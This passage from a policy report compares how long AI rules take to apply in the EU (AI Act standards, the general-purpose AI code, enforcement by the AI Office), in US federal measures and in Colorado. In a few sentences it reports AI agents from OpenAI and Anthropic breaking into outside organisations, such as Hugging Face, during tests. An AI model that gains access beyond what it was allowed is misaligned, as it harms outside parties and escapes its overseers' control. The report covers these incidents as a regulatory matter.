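The committee had little existing work to draw on. According to Smith, the Commission asked for standards in areas with no established state of the art. European committees normally prefer to adopt an international standard if a suitable one exists. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, but ruled it out because its concept of risk and overall purpose differed too much from the Act's. JTC 21 therefore had to write EN 18286.

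The Act's harmonised standards must protect both safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. Earlier harmonised standards mostly dealt with product safety, where engineers can often test for hazards directly, for example by measuring the strength of a lift cable. In a letter to Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that protecting fundamental rights through standards "might appear as a new challenge". The European Files, a policy magazine, notes that some subjects, such as trustworthiness, still lack scientific consensus. A drafting committee can't easily write a reproducible test for a property that researchers define differently.

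Hundreds of experts take part in JTC 21, which Smith calls one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. But its secretariat told national officials that many of these experts had never drafted a standard before. The committee works by consensus, so each additional member brings knowledge but also another opinion to reconcile. Smith adds that the standards organisations had limited resources for a job of this size.

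The Commission also made its request in May 2023, before the law was final. The request was based on the Commission's own proposal, but the AI Act was signed 13 months later with different wording. The Commission did not update the request to match the final text until June 2025. In February 2025, two months before the original deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail, the scope of the standards and the way they fitted together.

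Even so, starting early probably saved time. If the Commission had waited to start until the AI Act was signed in June 2024, and EN 18286 had still taken almost 41 months, the standard would have been cited in November 2027, a few weeks before the postponed rules apply.

Late standards are common in the EU, which suggests that the novelty of AI only partly explains the delay in AI standards. Smith lists delays in standards for medical devices, radio equipment and machinery, and reports that revising a standard for cement, a long-established material, has taken more than a decade. The shared cause is more likely to be the procedure, which involves consultation and a search for consensus. The Commission allowed 23 months for the AI standards, which left little time for these steps. EN 18286 took longer than that just to reach its public enquiry.

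### Speed against consensus

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups, which normally write the drafts, would receive them for information and final comments. CEN and CENELEC would also skip the formal vote on any draft approved at the enquiry stage.

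The measures came amid heated debates among the committee's experts about working methods, participation rules and governance, which Smith reports in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*. Smith sees a conflict between meeting the Act's deadline and producing standards that are technically sound and have broad support.

CEN and CENELEC replied that the process remained open, because every draft would still go to the working groups and then to a public enquiry. That is true, but an expert who comments on a nearly finished text has less influence than one who helps to write it. This matters most for small organisations, which may have joined a working group to shape the early drafts. Skipping the vote also delays corrections, because when a draft passes its enquiry and goes straight to publication, the drafters deal with the comments only in the next version. The Commission could then cite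 a standard containing a flaw that a company or consumer group had pointed out during the enquiry, unless its own assessment caught the problem.

But a late standard also harms the people the objectors want to protect, because it gives legislators a reason to postpone the high-risk duties, as they did in 2026. An imperfect standard that the committee revises within a year or two may protect people better than a good one that arrives after another postponement.

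It is hard to tell how much the measures helped. EN 18286 was already about to enter its enquiry when the boards met, and it still went through the usual formal vote, so the measures did little to speed its publication. Four other drafts had reached public enquiry by July 2026, but they might have done so without the measures. The drafts on bias and data had not reached that stage, and with their enquiries expected only in September, they had little chance of meeting the fourth-quarter target.

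### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained in July 2025 about the secrecy of the process. The public could not see which companies or organisations the members of JTC 21 worked for, or read the minutes of its meetings. The group argued that large technology companies dominated the committee, and it wanted consultants to disclose their clients.

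Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, explains why the matter goes beyond the internal affairs of two private organisations. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards "form part of EU law" and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail. Drafters of AI standards also make choices about how much to protect people's rights.

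The European Commission replied in February 2026 that it did not know the experts' affiliations, because the committee's online platform shows only the national body that appointed each one. It cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own advisory groups, saying these would exclude companies that make AI systems and understand them best. It opposed disclosing the minutes, arguing that a draft has no legal effect before citation and that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards.

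The questionnaire doesn't settle the dispute. It counts people, and a company that pays several full-time specialists can do more drafting than a charity with one part-time expert. It also doesn't show who pays the consultants. But not all the evidence points to corporate control. An EU-funded association of small businesses chairs the working group for the standards on risk management and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the group on inclusiveness.

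Anjinho wrote to the Commission again on 30 April, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work, but asked what legal means it has to make CEN and CENELEC more open. The inquiry ended on 25 November with no finding of maladministration, according to the Ombudsman's case page, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*. Anjinho still asked the Commission to improve transparency, as the Ombudsman announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). By then most of the drafts had been through their public enquiry, so greater openness would come too late to affect much of their content.

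### Common specifications

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write its own technical requirements, called common specifications, if a standard is late, does not match the request or fails to deal adequately with fundamental rights. Companies that follow these specifications get the same presumption of compliance as companies that follow the standards.

Lateness alone does not justify using this power. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced by Springlex (2024), the Commission should first consider whether a standard is late because it is technically complex. The Commission's 2025 request described the subject as "technically complex and novel", so the Commission would have had difficulty blaming CEN and CENELEC for the delay. Its officials would also have had to answer the same technical questions as JTC 21, with far fewer specialists.

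The Commission had not used its power to write common specifications by February 2026, when it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so. It would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its assessment. In the meantime, it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance can help a company decide what to do but does not give the company a presumption of compliance.

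## EU rules for general-purpose models and the codes of practice

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on schedule, even though no harmonised standard for them existed. The rules apply to developers of large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. Developers had to comply from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026.

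### What developers must do

The rules cover any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under Commission guidelines, summarised in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and was trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Its provider must document the model for regulators and for companies that build products on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

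Providers of the most advanced models have further duties, because these models may pose what the Act calls systemic risks. They must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

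The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises the models for the whole EU, so these rules did not depend on national regulators, whose late appointment helped to delay the high-risk rules. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact for market surveillance, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

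### The delay for newer and older models

The dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* give the following delays, in months from signature on 13 June 2024.

| | Models released since 2 August 2025 | Models released earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled delay | 14 | 38 |
| Slippage | 0 | 0 |
| Enforcement gap | 12 | 0 |
| Total delay | 26 | 38 |

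For newer models, the enforcement gap makes up almost half of the total time, which is still 16 months shorter than for high-risk systems in listed uses.

Suppose a developer released one model on 1 July 2025 and another on 1 October 2025. The October model needed a training-data summary on its release date. Without one, the developer was immediately in breach of the law, but the Commission could not impose a fine for another ten months. The July model does not need a summary until 2 August 2027, 25 months after its release. By then the Commission will have had the power to impose fines for a year, so it can penalise a breach from the first day.

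The exemption for older models ends in August 2027, whereas older high-risk systems may stay exempt for as long as their design does not change significantly. But a developer that replaces its models every year may withdraw an older model before that date, in which case the duties never apply to that model, only to its successors.

### A year of duties without fines

The European Commission used the year to prepare for enforcement and to hold what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers of the most advanced models. In these talks, it received information from developers and discussed how they could handle risk better. It describes the talks as its "first tool of choice" and said they would continue after August 2026, with formal powers in reserve.

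The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025) reported that individuals could already sue providers under the new law. Lawsuits were probably a weak substitute for a regulator, because much of the required documentation goes only to authorities and business customers, so an outsider would have trouble finding out whether it existed.

Many developers disclosed little or nothing about their training data during the year, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published in August 2026. Some may have been within the law, since models released before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply. But the Commission later sent formal questions to companies that had not published the summary or had ignored its informal requests about copyright, which suggests that dialogue alone had not worked with every company.

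The gap also mattered for safety. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent running on two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that this happened days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks had applied to new models for almost a year, but the AI Office could not yet compel OpenAI to answer questions. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" and complained that Europe had responded with silence.

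It is unclear whether the Commission can fine a company for breaches during the year before August 2026. Article 101 of the EU AI Act, which covers fines, requires the Commission to consider how long a breach lasted but does not mention that period. A breach that continues after August 2026 is easier to punish than one the company corrected earlier.

### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The AI Act only outlines the duties for general-purpose models, so legislators asked for a code of practice to fill in the details. The code was due by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties applied. The Commission released it in July, about two months late. That was a short delay by the standards of EU technical documents, but because the application date stayed the same, companies lost most of the time they should have had to study the final text.

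The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to Soares, its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign.

Meta has the same duties as the others and faces the same maximum fine, but it has to show that it complies in a different way. If the AI Office asks whether a developer has properly tested a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, Google can show that it followed the safety chapter, which the Commission has endorsed. Meta has to explain its own method and persuade officials that it is good enough.

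Signing gives a company such as Google a recognised way to show that it complies, but not the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard. The European Union wrote in the preamble to the Digital Omnibus that codes have "limited legal effect", so legislators removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal implementing act.

Signing a code can also affect the size of a fine, because the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount. Article 101 does not specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine, but a company that kept them could reasonably expect leniency. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act, failing to answer a request properly, refusing access to a model, or ignoring an order to take corrective measures, but not solely for breaking a commitment in a code.

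In practice, the code also puts pressure on companies that have not signed it. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission had told them to expect more scrutiny. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects companies to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, officials are judging all providers against a voluntary code.

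### Why the code came sooner than the standards

Even counting from the day the AI Act was signed, the code took about 13 months, compared with almost 41 for EN 18286, the quality management standard. Much of the difference arose because the Commission organised the drafting of the code and then endorsed the result, without the public enquiry and national vote that a standard normally goes through.

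The code's weaker legal effect probably helped too. A standard limits what regulators can demand, so its requirements must be precise enough for different people to check in the same way. A code can describe a sound process and let the AI Office decide whether a company's evidence is convincing. The code also has far fewer users, since only a few companies develop the most capable models, while the high-risk standards have to suit hospitals, banks, schools and police forces.

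The drawback is less certainty, because a company can follow the whole code and still be found to have broken the law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society and other campaign groups raised a different weakness. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. A harmonised standard would not solve that problem on its own, because a regulator would still have to check whether the company had followed it.

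As of October 2026, according to EPRS, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It refers developers to the code instead. If it made a request in January 2027 and the work took as long as EN 18286, the first standard would gain legal effect around June 2030. By then, developers might have long since replaced the models its tests were designed for. For frontier models, a code seems better than a standard, at least for now, because the Commission can revise it sooner.

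### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50 of the AI Act sets transparency duties for AI systems, not for the models inside them. Chatbot makers must ensure users know they are dealing with AI. Anyone who publishes a deepfake professionally must label it, and organisations that use emotion recognition must inform the people they analyse. Makers of generative systems must add machine-readable marks to text, images, audio and video so that software can detect AI-generated content.

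These duties applied from 2 August 2026, 26 months after signature, and were formally enforceable from the same day. A breach can cost a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Digital Omnibus postponed only the marking duty, and only for systems already on the market, whose makers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. An image generator launched in July 2026 could therefore produce unmarked pictures for four more months, while one launched on 3 August had to mark its output from the first day. For the older systems, the total delay was 30 months, of which 26 were originally scheduled and 4 were added by the postponement. Legislators wanted to give companies time to adapt without disrupting the market, but the amendment entered into force only six days before the duty was originally due to apply.

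Marking is technically harder than displaying a notice. According to 高, OpenAI described two complementary methods in August: Content Credentials, which attach information about a file's origin, and SynthID, which puts a watermark in the content itself. The company had extended them to audio and planned to cover text later, as standards matured, although the duty already includes text.

As with general-purpose models, a voluntary code sets out how to comply, but following it does not create a presumption of compliance. The Commission's first list of signatories, published when the duties began, had more than 180 names, including OpenAI. The Commission also designed three optional icons for labelling AI content.

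Enforcement is less uniform for chatbots than for the models they run on. The AI Office supervises a chatbot if its developer, or another company in the developer's group, also makes the underlying model, as with OpenAI's ChatGPT. If a small firm builds a chatbot on another company's model, a national authority is usually responsible. If the country has not appointed one, nobody can yet penalise the firm, despite the common start date.

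Some of the exceptions are vague too. For example, a company doesn't have to disclose that a chatbot is AI if this is obvious. Desara Dushi, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the test comes from the "average consumer" standard in EU consumer law and leaves room for interpretation. What is obvious may also change as AI improves. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface said that nobody can reliably predict how future systems will look or what using them will feel like.

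### The AI Office's first steps

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after receiving them and almost 13 months after model providers' duties began. Mätzler reports that the office sent providers formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risks.

Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that officials wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. They also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how companies monitor a model after release. Some leading developers received no such request, because they had already been in close contact with the Commission. Separately, more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with the copyright rules.

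If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for not answering. It can also evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk, or restrict or recall the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents at the Commission's daily briefing on 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). "Fully enforced" was an overstatement, since the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 and the Commission had so far only asked questions.

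In October, the AI Office began asking about particular incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office had sent requests to OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face and to Anthropic about a model that had gained access to three outside organisations. Officials had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. By late November, according to Uuk, the Commission had also asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

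Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026, neither company faced a formal investigation, and the Commission had announced no fine under the rules for general-purpose models.

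The Commission may have trouble proving a breach because the AI Act exempts research, and both companies' models attacked outsiders during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the law reaches that far. If the experts are right, the AI Office's power to punish breaches does not extend to the stage of development at which these incidents happened.

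Staffing is another limit. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 employees, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more employees, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation that wants early and active enforcement, argued that such a small staff should focus on the few companies with the most capable models. Touzet expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

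The Commission faces political pressure against enforcement. When it announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Nothing in the public record shows that this pressure has slowed the AI Office. Four months without a fine is also consistent with ordinary procedure, because the Commission must give a company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before fining it.

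## US federal rules withdrawn before they took effect

The EU set new dates for the high-risk rules it postponed, but two US federal measures on frontier AI (the most capable models and the chips that train them) ended without a new date. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed an ongoing requirement to report large training runs, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order behind it. In January 2025, the department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered exports of chips and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule.

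### How a federal agency makes a rule

Federal agencies write many of the detailed rules that companies follow, usually through notice-and-comment rulemaking, a procedure set by the Administrative Procedure Act. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the steps.

Officials identify a problem, gather information and get their managers' approval to write a rule. They then draft the text and analyse its effects, such as added paperwork and the burden on small businesses. If the rule is significant, for instance because it raises new policy questions or would affect the economy by at least $100 million a year, the draft goes to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). OIRA coordinates the views of other departments and generally has 90 days to finish its review. The agency then publishes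 the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and invites public comments.

When the comment period closes, the agency must respond to the comments, either by changing the rule or by addressing them in the final text. A significant rule goes through OIRA again. The agency then publishes the final rule with its effective date and sends it to Congress, which can disapprove it under a special procedure. Companies and campaign groups can challenge a final rule in court, and a judge may block it.

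All the drafting, review and comment comes before final publication, and so before the total delay begins.

### How long rulemaking takes

GAO randomly selected 16 major or otherwise significant rules that four agencies had published between January 2006 and May 2008. It asked the agencies when work on each rule had begun and checked their files. The rules took just over four years on average from that start to final publication, with a range of about one year to nearly 14. A few very slow rules raised the average, and the median was just under three years. The averages below, in years, come from GAO's timelines for four rules at each agency.

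| Agency | Start to final rule | Proposal to final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Department of Transportation | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Food and Drug Administration | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| All 16 rules | 4.2 | 1.6 |

More than half of the rulemaking time passed before the public saw a proposal. Complex subjects, changing priorities and repeated reviews slowed the work, while a deadline from Congress or a court could speed it up. The Securities and Exchange Commission was the fastest of the four agencies and the only one whose rules OIRA does not review.

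The sample is small, and GAO warned that it does not represent all agencies or rules. The start dates are the agencies' own estimates, and staff had sometimes already worked on the subject for years. The sample also leaves out abandoned rules.

A later study by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, found a shorter average of about 2.5 years for rules with large economic effects, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). The study counted from when a rule first appeared in the government's regulatory agenda, a published list of planned rules. The average was over four years when the agency had asked for public views before drafting a proposal. That extra step may cause delay, or agencies may use it mainly for rules that are already difficult.

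### Reports on frontier training runs

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report on their work. For this it relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President demand information from companies to assess the industries that national defence depends on. The Independent reported in January 2024 that the reporting requirement was the order's main goal for its first 90 days.

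Commerce met the deadline by starting with a survey instead of a rule. On 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order, it sent mandatory questions to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The Act lets the government use subpoenas and inspections to get answers, so the duty was enforceable from the start. The total delay was under three months, compared with 26 months for the EU's rules on new general-purpose models.

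By October 2024, companies had given the Commerce Department the results of red-team tests (in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously), their plans to train powerful models, and details of the large computing clusters they owned, according to the department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). The department did not name the companies or say how many had replied. The answers are confidential under the Act, so outsiders can't judge how complete they were.

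The survey collected information only once, but the order called for ongoing reports. On 11 September 2024, Commerce proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, a company would have had to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations that it was conducting or planned for the next six months. That threshold is a thousand times the amount of computing that makes a model general-purpose under the EU's guidelines. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report.

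After each notification, Commerce would have sent the company questions about its safety tests and its protection of model weights, with 30 days to reply. These included tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and noted that virtually no model then in use had needed that much computing. The rule would therefore have covered the next generation of models while companies were planning them, giving officials some warning before release.

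Commerce ran out of time to finish the rule before the presidential inauguration. It had taken more than ten months to publish the proposal, and the comment period closed on 11 October, which left 101 days. The rule was significant, so OIRA had to review the final version. If that review had taken the full 90 days, Commerce would have had 11 days to read the comments and revise the text. In GAO's sample, no rule with a separate proposal went from proposal to final publication in less than five months, and Commerce had little more than four between its proposal and the inauguration.

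President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows that the government's spring 2025 agenda still listed the proposed reporting rule at the final stage, though an agenda entry is only a plan and isn't binding. The revocation left the Defense Production Act in place, so a later president could order a new survey about as quickly if Congress keeps the Act in force.

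### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department can issue export controls without first proposing them, because the notice-and-comment requirements do not cover military or foreign affairs functions. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did this with the AI Diffusion Rule, published in the Federal Register as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It was an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency collects comments.

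The rule set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips. It also required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models, a new control that applied directly to what frontier developers make. According to GAO's legal decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the rule took effect on 13 January 2025, appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January and set 15 May as the compliance date, with some provisions following a year after publication. Most duties therefore had a four-month delay between publication and compliance, and all but five days of that period fell under the new administration.

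Chip companies and allied governments objected to the rule. On 13 May, two days before the compliance date, Commerce announced that it had told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule, and called the policies behind it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Commerce also promised a formal repeal, but wrote in the web version of the announcement that it had "announced" a rescission and in the PDF version, dated a day earlier, that it had "initiated" one.

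The difference mattered because the rule was already law. Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun to repeal the rule, and that the rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the repeal was finished. The compliance date therefore passed with the duties formally in force but unenforced. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says that companies were left unsure whether parts of the rule that restated earlier guidance were still valid.

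Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether Commerce should have submitted its announcement to Congress. In May 2026, GAO decided that a blanket policy of not enforcing a rule is itself a rule, so Commerce had to submit the policy to Congress before it could take effect. Commerce had argued that the announcement was only a preliminary step. GAO accepted that argument for the planned repeal but not for the order to stop enforcement, which was final and applied to everyone.

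The decision only loosely limits how informally an agency can drop a rule. Sending a document to Congress takes far less time than notice and comment, and the policy stands unless Congress passes a resolution against it. GAO also issued the decision a year after the announcement, long after companies had stopped preparing for the rule.

BIS had hoped to propose a replacement for the Diffusion Rule in August 2025. In March 2026, Commerce withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). An official described the draft as preliminary. BIS did not formally repeal most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, until 19 November 2026, 18 months after the original compliance date.

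It did so in another interim final rule, which also introduced new controls. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from avoiding chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. The new controls applied from the day of publication, three days after BIS filed the text for public inspection. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

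### Fast to start and easy to stop

| Measure | Adoption | Duty began | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey under Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | 26 January 2024 | Order revoked on 20 January 2025 |
| Quarterly reports on training runs | None | Never | Proposed but not final when the order ended |
| AI Diffusion Rule, most provisions | 15 January 2025 | 15 May 2025, on paper only | Mostly repealed on 19 November 2026 |
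| Controls on remote access to chips | 19 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | In force |

Executive action produced the shortest delays of any measure covered so far, but it was also easy to reverse. A president can revoke an order with a signature, and a proposal that depends on the order then loses its purpose. An agency has to make a new rule to repeal a final one, but Commerce stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule with a press release and left the repeal for later. The new administration could have done the same with the reporting rule if Commerce had finished it in December 2024.

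When a rule is withdrawn, companies may have no new date to plan around. In May 2025, exporters had no later date for the Diffusion Rule, which might never take effect, whereas European companies were given one for the high-risk rules.

Bad timing explains part of this. Biden signed the order less than 15 months before leaving office, and Commerce published the Diffusion Rule with five days left. GAO's 2009 review found that agencies issue more rules in the last months of an outgoing administration when the other party is about to take over. New administrations usually freeze these late rules. A rule that takes effect early in a president's term could bind companies for three years or more before facing that risk. But given GAO's four-year average, an agency that starts on inauguration day and follows the full procedure may need the whole term to publish the rule.

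A short-lived duty can still be useful. The survey gave officials information about frontier models and computing clusters within a few months, before the EU had signed its AI Act. But to see how risks were changing, officials would need a series of reports over several years, which the survey could not provide.

### Bills in Congress

A statute is harder to undo than an order, because Congress has to pass another statute to repeal it, but it also takes longer to make. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), an MIT-led study of 684 federal documents on AI, found that several enacted measures had taken more than a year from proposal to enactment, and gave three examples.

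| Measure | Days from proposal to enactment |
|---|---|
| Weather-service research fellowship, with AI as a possible topic | 664 |
| AI training for government purchasing staff | 445 |
| Changes to systems and processes against human trafficking | 435 |

These measures direct the government to fund research, train its staff or change its own systems, and none of them regulates AI developers. They should be easier to agree on than a costly duty for a powerful industry, yet the slowest took almost 22 months. The EU's AI Act took 38 months, but it is a far longer law and affects thousands of companies. The three figures are not averages, because Hung and colleagues picked them to illustrate slow cases.

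The count also leaves out any rulemaking after enactment. If a law on frontier models took 664 days to pass and an agency then took 2.5 years, Public Citizen's average, to work out the details, the final rule would come more than four years after the bill was introduced. Congress could shorten this by writing the duties into the statute or by setting the agency a deadline.

Hung and colleagues contrast these times with the less than 100 days between OpenAI's releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because a new version number does not necessarily mean a new risk that the law does not cover.

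### Federal duties in late 2026

The United States had no comprehensive federal AI statute as of 15 August 2026, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). The federal government relies mainly on executive policy and on agencies' existing powers over particular industries. Its main framework for managing AI risk, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary. Many of the binding rules come from the states, despite federal pressure to hold back.

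The November chip rule binds frontier developers only in some activities. A developer needs a licence to export controlled chips to certain countries, for example, but training a powerful model does not trigger the requirement. The repealed control on model weights was the only federal export rule written specifically for such models. General laws, such as those on fraud, still apply to AI companies.

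On this evidence, no federal rule in force in early December 2026 requires a company to report a large training run, test a frontier model before release or give the government its safety results. Companies can still cooperate voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2024 when they signed agreements letting Commerce's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Although both companies are American, they currently have more extensive legal duties on frontier safety to the European Commission than to their own federal government.

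## Colorado's AI Act

In May 2024, Colorado adopted what supporters called the first comprehensive AI law in the United States. Its requirements were due to apply in February 2026, but legislators postponed them and then, in May 2026, replaced the law with a narrower one that applies from 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the 2024 law as "never implemented".

### What the 2024 law required

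The law, Senate Bill 24-205, covered AI systems that make or heavily influence important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a home or medical care. It aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment caused by the use of AI. The Colorado General Assembly's page on the bill, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), summarises the duties it imposes.

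Developers and deployers (the companies that use a system to make decisions) had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. A company that followed specific provisions was presumed to have met this standard unless the state showed otherwise.

The Act would have required the developer of software that ranks job applicants to give employers the documents needed to assess the software's impact. An employer that bought the software would have had to complete that assessment, run a risk-management programme and review the software every year. It would also have had to tell applicants about the software, let them correct their data, and offer an appeal to a human if technically feasible. Either company would have had 90 days to report discrimination it discovered to the state attorney general, who alone could enforce the law.

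### The delay so far

| Event | Date | Application date set |
|---|---|---|
| Governor signs Senate Bill 24-205 | 17 May 2024 | 1 February 2026 |
| Special session postpones it | August 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
| Governor signs Senate Bill 26-189 | 14 May 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The originally scheduled delay was 20½ months. The special session postponed the start by five months and the replacement law by another six, and ten of those 11 extra months had passed by early December 2026. Some of the original duties will never apply. For those that survive, the total delay will be 31½ months if the January date holds.

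The replacement law is scheduled to take effect seven and a half months after it was signed. That short gap understates Colorado's delay, because people in the state have been waiting for some of the same rights since 2024.

Read literally, the signed text of the replacement law may technically have left the 2024 law's duties in force for the second half of 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* repeals those duties only from 1 January 2027 and does not move their start date of 30 June 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) says instead that the 2024 law will not take effect. The question has had little practical effect, because a federal court had suspended enforcement in April.

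### Why legislators kept reopening the law

The 2024 bill went from introduction to final passage in 28 days, which left little time to settle disagreements. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it in their 2025 session, before it applied, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Companies therefore knew from the start that their duties might change before they had to comply.

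Legislators failed to agree in the regular session of 2025. Polis called a special session that August, partly to deal with the AI law. Several competing bills died, and legislators could agree only to delay the law, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* recounts. In October, Polis set up a working group that included lawmakers and staff from the governor's and attorney general's offices. The group published a proposal in mid-March 2026, and the legislature adopted it almost word for word.

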